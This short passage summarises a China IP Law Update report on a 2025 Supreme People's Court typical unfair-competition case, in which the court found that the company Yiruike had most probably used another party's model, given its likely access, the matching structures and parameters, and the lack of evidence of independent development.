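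China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to the model, how closely the structures and parameters matched, and whether there was evidence of independent development. The court concluded that direct use was highly probable, and held that Yiruike must bear the consequences of not producing enough evidence to the contrary.
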